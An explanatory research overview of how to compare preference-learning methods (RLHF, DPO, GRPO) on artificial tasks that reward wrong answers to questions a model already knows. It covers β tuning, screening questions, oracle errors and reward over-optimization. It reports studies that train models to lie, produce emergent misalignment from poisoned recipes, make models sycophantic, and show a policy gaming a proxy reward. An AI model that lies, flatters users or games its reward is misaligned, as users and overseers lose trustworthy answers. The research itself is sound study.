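# Synthetic Testbeds for Comparing Preference-Learning Methods

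## Why compare preference-learning methods on artificial tasks?

Preference learning trains a language model on judgements that one answer is better than another. Developers apply it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Researchers have proposed dozens of preference-learning methods. They usually compare them by training models on large collections of human judgements and then asking people or another language model to pick the better replies. Some researchers instead use artificial tasks, where they write the rule that decides which answer wins and so know in advance what successful training should look like.

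One such task takes questions that the model already answers correctly and rewards it for answering wrongly, though nobody wants the resulting model. The model almost never gave the rewarded answers before training, so an experimenter can measure how much training changed its behavior.

The *policy* is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible answers y to a prompt x. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, which researchers use as the baseline for measuring change. A *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt, one of them labeled as preferred. For the prompt "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" the pair might be "Mercury" and "Venus". An annotator would normally choose "Mercury", but an experimenter can apply an *inverted preference*, a rule that labels incorrect answers as preferred,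 and choose "Venus" instead.

### Four ways to train a policy

Most training recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning, which needs written answers but no comparisons between them. It raises the probability of each successive token (a word or fragment of a word) in those answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this token-by-token imitation with preference training, which works on whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid.

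Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic form of preference training, adds a second network, the reward model, which researchers train on the preference pairs to give preferred answers higher scores. The policy then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

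Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the sampling. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the policy can be trained directly on a fixed set of pairs by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

When a program can check the answer, a learned score is unnecessary. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards compares the model's final answer with a key, or runs its code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. An answer key is convenient for experiments because researchers can use it to select written examples for supervised fine-tuning, label pairs for DPO or a reward model, and compute the reward directly.

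### The objective behind the methods

A preference pair records who won and nothing about the margin. To get from wins to numbers, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden score, its reward r. The probability that answer A beats answer B is

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

The probability that A wins depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A wins half the time when the rewards are equal, 73% of the time when its reward is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. The model would need an infinite gap to represent a judge who never errs, so it is an awkward fit for a task with a fixed answer key.

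Given a reward, the standard objective asks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. One computes it by drawing answers from the policy and averaging log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over them. It is zero when the policy and reference model agree, and it grows as the policy puts weight on answers that the reference model rarely gives. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model to increase reward. Lambert notes that researchers talk of spending a "KL budget".

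This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues took from earlier work and built DPO on:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimum is found by multiplying each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then dividing these products by their total, Z(x), so that the probabilities sum to 1. Reward and β enter only as a ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so if the reference model gives one wrong answer three times as often as another with the same reward, the optimum does too.

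### One question, two values of β

Suppose the reference model answers a question wrongly 1% of the time, and the experimenter pays 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For rewards of this kind Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a closed formula. If p is the share of rewarded answers in the reference model, their share at the optimum is

p × exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p × exp(1/β)).

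At β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(10), or about 22,026. It raises the weight of the wrong answers from 0.01 to about 220, while the weight of the right answers stays at 0.99, so the optimal policy is wrong 99.6% of the time. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is only 7.4, and the optimal policy is wrong 6.9% of the time. The KL divergence is 4.56 nats (units of natural logarithm) at β = 0.1 and 0.077 nats at β = 0.5.

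An experimenter might run one method with this setting at 0.1 and a rival with it at 0.5, then report that the first reversed the answer while the second barely changed it. Both methods may have solved their assigned problem perfectly, and the experimenter has attributed to the methods a difference caused by the setting.

The same formula causes problems within a single method, because a set of questions will include some that the model nearly gets wrong and others that it rarely gets wrong.

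| Wrong answers in the reference model | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.2 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 88.1% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 60.0% | 6.9% |
| 0.01% | 68.8% | 1.5% | 0.07% |

The same β sets a different target for each row. Dymetman therefore objects to holding β constant across base models and prefers to fix the share of rewarded answers that training should reach, then calculate β from it. A target of 90% needs a β of about 0.45 if the reference model starts at 50%, 0.23 if it starts at 10%, and 0.15 if it starts at 1%. Calculating β this way requires an estimate of the starting share, but for short questions with an answer key, that takes little more than some sampling.

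Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for checkable rewards, and found that over repeated rounds its success rate settles at a level that depends on the reference model's success rate and the KL weight. In theory, then, the two quantities in the formula also govern an actual algorithm. But the formula's optimum is taken over all possible distributions, and a given network may be unable to represent it. Dymetman shows this with a toy model of 27 three-token sequences, nine of which earn the reward because their first and last tokens match. A policy that conditions only on the previous token cannot reproduce the ideal mixture of the nine, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% of its probability on a single sequence.

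Using the same β for every method does not solve the problem either, because β means different things in different methods. PPO applies the KL penalty at every update, whereas in DPO, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, the constraint holds at the solution and does not restrain the policy during training. The scale of β also changes with the objective. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers training that gives a reward if any one of k attempts succeeds, and finds that the effective β depends on k and on the success rate of the very policy being solved for.

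It is fairer to run each method at many settings and compare whole curves of reward against KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-2-large, a small model by present standards. The policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward, used both to label the preference pairs and to score the results. Over 22 runs, with β between 0.05 and 5 for DPO and four KL targets for PPO, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. An unlucky choice of β cannot explain a gap between entire curves. PPO's other settings still might, and the researchers had invented DPO themselves. The design is sound, but it only works when the true reward is known.

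### What nobody knows about real preference data

For their other experiments, on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no such reward. They used win rates instead, with GPT-4 as the judge, and checked its judgments against people's. Two people judging the same pair of summaries agreed 65% of the time when one summary came from DPO and the other from PPO at its best setting, and 87% of the time when both came from PPO, one at its best setting and one at its worst. Human labels were therefore noisier when the two policies were close in quality, which is when reliable labels matter most for a comparison.

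GPT-4 favored longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. With a plain judging prompt, it preferred DPO's summaries to the best PPO summaries 47% of the time. When the researchers added a request for concision to the prompt, the figure rose to 54%, which changed the winner from PPO to DPO. Human judges preferred DPO 58% of the time. A policy trained on such judgements can learn the same preference for length and repetition, and Lambert lists length bias among the known hazards of RLHF, along with noisy data and reward models that only approximate what people want.

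There may not be a single hidden reward to recover. Raheja and Pochhi review evidence of cyclic human preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No assignment of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Annotators also differ from one another, and researchers cannot tell from pairwise labels alone which kinds of annotator produced them.

Methods are also tuned unequally. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) used fairly typical settings. It tuned only the KL penalty for PPO, to keep the divergence below 6, and ran DPO at β = 0.1 and two related methods, KTO and ORPO, at 0.5. ORPO has no reference model, so its 0.5 cannot be the weight of a penalty for moving away from one. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tried to remove such differences by running many methods in one code base on the same data, and found that none of 20 DPO variants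 significantly beat the original. Yet Li's DPO-type methods used β = 0.1, while the reinforcement-learning runs used a KL weight of zero. Reinforcement learning beat DPO by 8.9 points on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the missing penalty may explain some of that lead.

Tuning one setting can change a method's results by more than most of the gaps that papers report between methods. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) gave eight DPO-type methods a common search over at least six values of β and four learning rates. One of them, ASFT, had no β in its published form, and adding and tuning one raised its win rate on a summarisation task by 43.4 percentage points. Many advantages that earlier papers had claimed for particular methods disappeared under the common search. On some of the harder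 tasks, a difference remained between losses that compare two answers and losses that treat each answer alone.

### What an artificial task fixes, and its price

Researchers can tune methods carefully on any data, but on an artificial task they also know the right outcome. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a task with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. When some pairs were more frequent in the data than others, DPO produced a policy that gave the three answers probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. The best answer became the least likely, and the average reward fell below its starting level. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raised the average reward as it should. On real data, a researcher would have no true rewards to average and could easily mistake the first result for an accurate picture of what annotators like.

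The experimenter can also control how unreliable the labels are. For a set of control tasks (not language tasks), *ResponseRank* (2025) generated preference labels from a known reward and added chosen amounts of noise, so that the harm from noise could be measured separately. An answer key removes the need for a judge, because whether a string matches the key doesn't depend on how long or charming the rest of the reply is. And because the reference model's starting probabilities can be measured, the experimenter can calculate the target probabilities each β implies before training begins.

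Artificial tasks are less realistic than human preference data. An answer key reduces preference to one bit, while people weigh accuracy against tone and brevity and disagree about the weights. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines what fitting a Bradley-Terry model yields when no such model produced the data. A task whose labels follow a single score by construction cannot be used to study that question. Inverted questions also differ from the usual DPO recipe, in which both answers in a pair are sampled from the reference model. The model is therefore reasonably likely to produce either answer, and training shifts probability between them. Reversing an answer that the model gives 99% of the time requires a much larger change, and a method that does this well may not be good at smaller adjustments. Even among ordinary mathematics tests, Li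 found that the ranking of methods changed with the task and the size of the model.

No established benchmark seems to combine inverted questions, labels from a fixed key, matched values of β and a check on everything training should not have changed. Researchers have studied these pieces separately, so anyone who wants the full comparison has to put them together.

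## How are questions a model already answers turned into a preference task?

The experimenter starts with a set of questions and an answer key. They sample the model's answers to each question many times, discard the questions it sometimes gets wrong, and split the rest into training and test sets. For each training question, they pair the right answer with a wrong one and, following the inverted preference, label the wrong one as preferred. For example, if the model almost always answers "Paris" when asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, the experimenter might label "Madrid" as the preferred answer.

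Nearly every step involves a choice that affects what the finished task measures.

### Screening the questions

However many times a model answers correctly, it might still err on the next attempt. Repeated sampling can only put a limit on how often. A model that gets a question wrong with probability e will answer it correctly n times in a row with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for e gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate when all n samples are correct:

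1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Samples, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Twenty correct samples are compatible with a model that errs one time in eight. For larger numbers of samples n, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is close to 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many samples. The samples must also be random draws, because a model set to give its single most probable answer will repeat that answer, and the repeats add no information.

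The bound holds for a question chosen in advance, but screening selects questions from a large pool, and some pass by luck. Suppose the model errs 1% of the time on 500 questions and 10% of the time on another 500. A 20-sample screen would keep about 409 of the easier questions and 61 of the harder ones, so 13% of the resulting set would have an error rate of 10%. A 100-sample screen would remove practically all the harder questions, but also about 317 of the easier ones. An easy precaution is to draw new samples for the questions that pass and estimate the starting error rate from those samples alone.

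In a 2026 blog post on honesty training, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested models on factual questions that GPT-4.1 answers correctly. They report GPT-4.1's error rate on those questions as 9% in one place and essentially zero in another. This gap could arise because the model answered some questions correctly during selection but wrongly on a second attempt.

Screening also covers only the wording that the experimenter sampled. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) wrapped trivia questions in 16 conversational frames, one of which begins "Can you tell me". Screening results from one frame might not hold in the other fifteen, so it makes sense to spread the samples across frames.

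An upper bound on the rate of wrong answers isn't enough to choose β. To make the optimal policy wrong 90% of the time, a question that starts with 3% wrong answers needs a β of about 0.18, while one that starts with 0.01% needs about 0.09. Both questions will often pass a 20-sample screen. If the questions are multiple-choice and the experimenter has access to the model's probabilities, they can read the probability of each option directly instead of estimating it from samples. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowingly Wrong* with six options per question. They rotated the options so that each appeared in every position, then averaged the probabilities to cancel any bias toward a particular letter.

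### Why reward wrong answers?

Wrong answers are rare before training and easy to check against a key. A task that rewarded politeness would have neither advantage, because most chat models are already polite and someone would have to judge what counts as polite.

The model also has the relevant knowledge before training begins, so the experiment tests a change of preference and not the learning of new material. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues checked for this knowledge when they trained models on single false facts, such as the claim that Britain voted to remain in the European Union. They tested 20 candidate facts with a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. They kept the 12 facts for which, before this training, the model strongly favored the true version. The probe's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random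 true statement above a random false one) was at least 0.75 on these facts. The rejected facts scored 0.4 or less, and all of them concerned events after the model's training data ended. The model has no earlier answer about such events, so training it on a false account teaches it something new.

The same researchers found signs that the old knowledge survives training. After they fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers, it gave wrong answers to new questions in free text, but it still put more probability on the true answer when given a list of options. However, the more wrong the training answers were, the worse their probe was at telling answers of that kind from true ones. Training had probably changed more than which answers the model gives, so a wrong-answer task isolates preference only approximately.

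### Dividing the questions

An experimenter rewards wrong answers on the *target questions* and wants the answers to the *retained questions* to stay the same. Both groups need some questions that are held out of training.

Something in each question has to show which group it belongs to. If the experimenter assigns capital cities to the two groups by coin toss, the policy can match the labels only by memorizing them one at a time. If every capital is a target question and every chemical symbol a retained question, a single rule covers both groups, and the experimenter can use held-out capitals to test whether the policy has learned the rule or only the trained answers. The trivia pool of Dubiński and colleagues contains both categories, along with historical dates and animal facts. An experimenter could also reward wrong answers to all the trivia questions, but would then have to take the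 retained questions from elsewhere, such as mathematics, and could not distinguish a change confined to one topic from a general drop in trivia accuracy.

Retained questions can be included in training, with the right answer preferred, or left out. If they are left out, nothing in the data shows where the errors should stop, and the errors are likely to spread. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained each model only on wrong answers, and its answers to held-out questions from the same domain were about as wrong as those in the training data. A method that kept the retained answers intact under those conditions would be limiting the errors even though the labels don't require it.

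Dubiński and colleagues built a dataset of the other type from recipes. They had GPT-4.1 write recipes for 3,000 fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and ordinary recipes for 3,000 dishes without fish. They mixed the two so that poisoned recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training data. The recipes share a format and differ in one visible feature, as a target-and-retained split requires. After training on the 20% mixture, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to a set of general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. Retained questions should therefore include some close to the target topic, where unwanted changes are most likely.

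If a fact appears in two conversational frames, both versions must go on the same side of the train/test split, or the held-out test will partly measure recall.

### Where the wrong answers come from

When a model always answers a question correctly, experimenters usually get wrong answers by asking it for them. Dubiński and colleagues started with 30,000 trivia prompts and gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B a standing instruction to answer trivia with obvious errors. GPT-4o then sorted the responses into refusals, correct answers, wrong answers with a hint that the error was deliberate, and confident wrong answers. The researchers kept only the confident wrong answers and regenerated the others up to 30 times. This left 6,000 prompts for which both models had produced a usable answer, and they named the dataset *Obvious Lies*.

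Villegas-Suarez and colleagues reused 16,073 trivia questions from this project and collected both right and wrong answers. The instructions for both ask for one short, confident sentence without hedging. The wrong-answer version also asks for a natural mistake, such as mixing up two related items or shifting a date. GPT-4o screened the wrong answers as before. The matched style is useful for building preference pairs because the right and wrong answers to a question then differ mainly in content.

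For mathematics, the same team used GSM8K, a set of school word problems with numerical answers. They instructed the model to make a mistake in one step and carry it through to the end. They then checked solutions against the answer key instead of using a language-model judge. They kept a solution meant to be wrong only if its final number differed from the key, and one meant to be right only if its number matched.

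Dubiński and colleagues left the instruction in the training examples because they were studying the effects of such instructions. A model trained that way could learn to lie when told to without changing what it prefers to say otherwise. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues removed the instruction and trained on only the question and answer, as an inverted-preference task requires.

Both teams describe answers written by the model being trained as on-policy. But they collected those answers before training, while giving the model an instruction, so training on them is offline in the sense used here. An answer that is typical when the model is instructed to lie may be extremely unlikely when the user asks the same question without that instruction.

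Dubiński and colleagues discarded every response containing a word that began with "a", so that a model trained on its own output would have something to learn. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues adopted the same rule. If an experimenter applied it only to the wrong answers in a preference dataset, a policy could tell the preferred answer from the wrong one by whether it contained words like "a" and "and". Applying it to the right answers too would remove every question whose answer is Athens or Argentina.

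Another option is to use the model's real mistakes on questions it sometimes gets wrong. Chaurasia and colleagues compared this with using foreign errors when training a model to confess to false answers. They sampled GPT-4.1 ten times on every question in MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and kept those it answered correctly 40% to 80% of the time. One version of the training data used the model's own wrong answers, and another used an option it never chose in the ten samples. With only ten samples, that option's probability could be as high as 26%, though it is probably much lower. The free-form versions of the two datasets covered the same 488 questions and differed only in the source of the wrong answers. On a separate set of factual questions that GPT-4.1 answers correctly, the model trained on foreign errors was wrong 48% of the time, against 11% for the model trained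 on its own mistakes. The gap is large, but the exact figures may not hold up because the researchers used one model and mostly one random seed.

An inverted task can't easily use the model's natural mistakes, which are the gentler kind of error. If a model misses a question 1% of the time, it produces a natural mistake only once in 100 samples on average, and that one mistake rules the question out under a screen that requires a perfect record. An experimenter who wants a low starting rate is therefore nearly always training on answers unlike the model's own, and can expect the spillover that comes with them.

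Wrong answers can also come from a mechanical rule, which takes little compute and avoids introducing a particular model's style. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used such rules to build DPO pairs in which the right answer was preferred. For classification tasks, the rejected answer was a random incorrect label, so swapping the two answers would give a usable inverted task. For GSM8K and the trivia set TriviaQA, the rejected answer was an empty string, so swapping would train the model to output nothing.

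### How wrong, and in what format?

An experimenter can reward any wrong answer or only a particular one. With any wrong answer rewarded, the policy only has to learn to avoid the correct one. With a fixed wrong answer, it must also memorize which one earns the reward, because a question about the Eiffel Tower gives no reason to choose Madrid over Lisbon. The fixed answer also starts with a lower probability. Suppose wrong answers make up 1% of the reference model's output and "Madrid" makes up a tenth of those. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy is wrong 60% of the time if every wrong answer earns the reward, but answers "Madrid" only 13% of the time if that is the only rewarded answer.

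A serious weakness of rewarding any error is that a broken model also scores well. On a question with four options, a policy that guesses at random is wrong 75% of the time, and in free text almost any gibberish differs from the answer key. A method that ruined the model could therefore appear very successful. If the reward goes to one fixed wrong option out of four, random guessing earns it only 25% of the time, so a high score means that the policy has learned something specific. An experimenter who rewards any error needs the retained questions, or a check that the answers are still fluent, to tell a reversed preference from damage to the model.

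Multiple-choice questions allow tighter control. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) used them to study wrong answers in training because the format allowed precise control over the number and influence of those answers. The experimenter can also compute the probability of every possible answer. But people mostly use chat models in free text, and the two formats can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, as they did for Qwen3.6-27B. If Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had tested it only with multiple-choice questions, they might have concluded that training had failed. Testing in both formats is therefore worthwhile, whichever one the training uses.

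Free-text answers also vary in how wrong they are. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues produced a range of errors by asking a model to rewrite its wrong answers three times, making them worse each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated the results from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. In their Eiffel Tower example, "Madrid" is in the mildest level, "London" in the middle one, and a tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico in the worst. London seems no more wrong than Madrid, so the finer distinctions are somewhat doubtful, although GPT-4.1's ratings of 350 mathematics answers correlated at 0.90 with GPT-4.1-mini's.

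An answer key marks all of these answers wrong, so two experimenters could both truthfully say that they had rewarded wrong answers while running very different tasks. Before training, the model presumably gives the absurd answer a far lower probability. How wrong the answers were also affected the side effects of training. In mathematics, the share of harmful answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. A comparison of methods should draw its wrong answers from one level, or at least from the same mixture for every method.

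### A task built from arithmetic

When answers can be computed, the experimenter can generate as many questions as needed. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) uses problems about the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. In the training data, a user always proposes the correct answer and the model confirms it. At test time, the user proposes a wrong answer, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 (the correct answer is 6), and asks whether it is right. A model that agrees has become sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear.

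The training data never rewards a falsehood, so this is not an inverted-preference task. "Agree with the user" and "agree when the user is right" fit every training example equally well, and the test shows which one the model has learned. Africa and Mani then applied seven kinds of consistency training, which trains a model to agree with its own outputs. Each kind reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs and more often made it worse. Most of these methods use the model's own answers as training targets, and none uses preference labels, so the result doesn't help rank preference-learning methods.

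The problems would be easy to convert into an inverted task. The user proposes 8, the preferred reply confirms it, and the rejected reply corrects it to 6. The experimenter can generate new number pairs for the held-out set and can probably adjust the starting error rate by using larger numbers. If the user is always wrong, however, a policy can satisfy every label by always agreeing, which is sycophancy rather than a preference for false answers. To separate the two, some users must propose the right answer, and the preferred reply to them must deny it.

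### What has been compared so far

No published study appears to have compared several preference-learning methods by rewarding wrong answers to questions that a model reliably answers correctly. Most studies that reward wrong answers use only supervised fine-tuning, and most comparisons of several methods reward correct answers.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) came fairly close to this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user requests in each of eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each request, it wrote a correct response, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on these responses. In separate runs, they used reinforcement learning on insecure code and three of the advice domains, with a language model grader that rewarded inaccurate responses. Every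 policy except the one trained to give wrong health advice eventually reached close to the maximum reward. This suggests that reinforcement learning can find and reinforce wrong answers even in a model with little tendency to give them.

The reinforcement-learning runs used a different model, o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers. Any difference between the two sets of results could come from the model, the data or the training method. Most of the requests were for advice, and there is no answer key for judging which advice is wrong. The differences between the runs mattered less for Wang and colleagues, who were studying when narrow training leads to broad misbehavior.

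In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, and then on the same questions with right ones. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the largest model's score rose to 0.80 after the first round and fell to 0.18 after the second, while the two smaller models recovered much less. A comparison of preference-learning methods could add a similar second round of training, since two methods that reverse an answer equally well may differ in how easily later training can undo the change.

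*Know When You're Wrong* compared supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO on identical data with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Supervised fine-tuning left the model's confidence well matched to its accuracy, and the other two methods made the match worse. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO on synthetic tasks that included mathematics and constrained instruction-following. They planted misleading shortcuts in the data rather than building the tasks on inverted answers. Both studies show that one dataset can serve several training methods.

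An experimenter could build the missing comparison mostly from these parts. The 16,073 trivia questions are a reasonable start. Drawing 100 answers to each would take 1.6 million samples, but stopping at the first error avoids most of the sampling on questions the model doesn't reliably know. The target questions could be about capital cities, and the retained ones about chemical symbols. The paired instructions from *Knowingly Wrong* would supply right and wrong sentences in the same style. Reinforcement learning would also need a checker for the answers the policy generates in training.

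The checker is the weakest part of this plan, because both trivia projects used a language model to judge whether an answer was wrong, and it can make mistakes. GSM8K has a numerical answer key, but its answers are worked solutions several lines long, which makes their probabilities harder to measure and gives a policy more ways to go wrong. Rewriting the trivia as multiple-choice questions would give an exact key and short answers, but the task would be less realistic. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning on their data and list DPO among the methods still to be tried.

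## What decides which answer is preferred?

An *oracle* is whatever supplies the preference labels or rewards in an experiment. For trivia questions, it might be an answer key or a language model instructed to grade answers. Every method in a comparison learns from the oracle's output, and the experimenter often scores the trained policies with the same oracle, so its mistakes can look like differences between methods.

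Experimenters mostly choose among four ways to decide which answer is preferred. A fixed rule compares an answer with a key, runs a calculator or a set of unit tests (short programs that check whether code gives the expected output), or counts words. A known utility function gives every answer a score that the experimenter has defined, and the experimenter can add random errors to the resulting labels. A *gold reward model* is a trained scoring network that stands in for human judgement and is treated as correct within the experiment. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that reads two answers and picks one.

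| Oracle | Cost of a label | Repeatability | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Close to zero, though unit tests take computing time | Same verdict every time | Misreads formats that its author did not foresee |
| Known utility with simulated noise | Close to zero | Same labels if the experimenter saves the random draws | Random errors at a chosen rate |
| Gold reward model | One pass through a large network per answer | Same score, apart from rounding | Quirks of its own training, which count as truth |
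| Prompted judge | At least one call to a language model | Can change with the prompt or the model version | Tastes in length and formatting |

### When a fixed rule is wrong

A deterministic oracle applies a fixed rule, so it always gives the same verdict on the same answers, even when that verdict is wrong. If the answer key contains "1/2", a program that compares strings will reject "0.5". A program that searches the reply for "Paris" will accept "not Paris but Madrid". Unit tests will pass a faulty program if it fails only on inputs they don't test.

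When training rewards correct answers, rejecting "0.5" does little damage, because the policy can earn the reward by writing "1/2". Under an inverted preference, the same mistake rewards a correct answer. Suppose the reference model answers a question wrongly 1% of the time, and the checker rejects 2% of its correct answers because of their format. Rewarded answers then make up 2.98% of the model's output, and two-thirds of them are correct. They all earn the same reward, so the optimal policy produces them in the same proportions. At β = 0.1, the checker would mark 99.9% of this policy's answers wrong, but only about 34% would be wrong, and nearly all the rest would be correct answers in formats the checker rejects.

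Unreadable output causes a similar problem. A checker for mathematics usually extracts the final number from a reply and compares it with the key. If it finds no number and the program only tests whether the result equals the key, the reply counts as wrong and earns the reward. Code that crashes before the first test would also earn it. Adding a third verdict, "unreadable", that earns no reward prevents this.

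For short answers, the experimenter can go further and reward only wrong answers that appear on a prepared list. For questions about capital cities, the list could contain every other capital. Gibberish and odd spellings of the right city would then earn no reward. Some real errors would also go unrewarded, but the policy could still earn the reward with many others.

### Checking the wrong answers in a dataset

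In software engineering, the test oracle problem is the lack of an easy, mechanical way to decide whether a program's output is correct. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) argues that the same problem affects datasets whose wrong answers come from a language model.

The argument came from a failed experiment. Ballı wanted to measure how well language models could tell factual answers from false ones in Turkish and English. A DeepSeek model wrote both answers for each Turkish item and was also one of the three judges. Another judge, GLM, scored 64% in Turkish and 96% on an English benchmark. The gap remained when the sample grew from 50 items to 500. When a different model wrote the Turkish items, GLM's score rose from 61% to 100%, which suggested that GLM had trouble with answers written by the DeepSeek model.

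The real cause was a setting that limited replies to five tokens. That was enough for a judge to answer "A" or "B", but it cut off the false answers as a model wrote them. When Ballı read the items, 81% of the false answers began with a truncated pleasantry such as "Of course", 12% repeated the factual answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. With a limit of 300 tokens, GLM scored 100% on the 80 items in the new test. The larger sample and the change of writer had both made the false result more convincing, because the results only summarized the judges' behavior and nobody had read the items.

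Ballı's remedy is to make each wrong answer by applying a mechanical rule to a known correct one. A program can then check every item by comparing the two strings, without understanding them. To demonstrate this, Ballı took 50 Turkish sentences containing numbers and had a program replace the first number in a random subset, leaving 20 unchanged. The string comparison correctly sorted all 50 into changed and unchanged.

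This was an easy test because a string comparison detects any unchanged sentence. The same comparison would have found the 12% of false answers in the original dataset that were copies. The others averaged two words, compared with 47 for the unaffected model's answers, so a word count would have raised suspicion about them. The argument is stronger for fluent mistakes, because no string comparison can establish that a well-written sentence from a language model is false, whereas changing the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 from 6 to 7 certainly makes the answer wrong. Ballı concedes that mechanical errors can look unnatural and include only the types of error that someone has programmed.

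For answers written by a model, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each generation condition before computing any statistics. If 30% of the items are faulty, a sample of 13 has a 99% chance of including at least one faulty item. If 2% are faulty, the same chance requires 228 items. Reading a small sample will therefore usually reveal a broken generator, but it can easily miss the small formatting leak in the earlier example.

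Mechanical alteration works well for fixed preference pairs, because the experimenter knows which answer the program changed. It can't label the answers that a policy writes during reinforcement learning, because there is no record of how they relate to the correct answer. For those, the experimenter needs a judge or a checker that uses an answer key.

A prompted judge can read any format, but its errors are harder to predict. Ballı also showed the judges the same factual answer twice, once plain and once after a bullet point. For answers of one or two words, DeepSeek's model chose the bulleted version 24% of the time in English and 43% in Turkish. For Turkish answers of 16 words or more, the rate was 81%. GLM's rate fell from about 90% to 65% as the answers got longer, and Gemini almost never chose the bullet. An experimenter can't measure such a bias once and subtract it from later results,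 because training may change the length of the policy's answers and, with it, the bias.

### Gold reward models and over-optimization

Human labels are expensive, and a study of reward models may need hundreds of thousands of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labelers with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. For each pair of answers from a policy, they always labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They generated 100,000 such labels, kept 10% for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

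They then optimized answers against a proxy while tracking the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but past a certain point the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. This is called *over-optimization*. In ordinary RLHF, a developer sees only the proxy score and can't detect the decline without new human judgements.

Gao and colleagues compared two ways of optimizing. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays as it is, writes n answers, and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of this procedure from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000. Their other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

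best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how strongly over-optimization counteracts it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero gain at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve declines more slowly and returns to zero gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. They acknowledge that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

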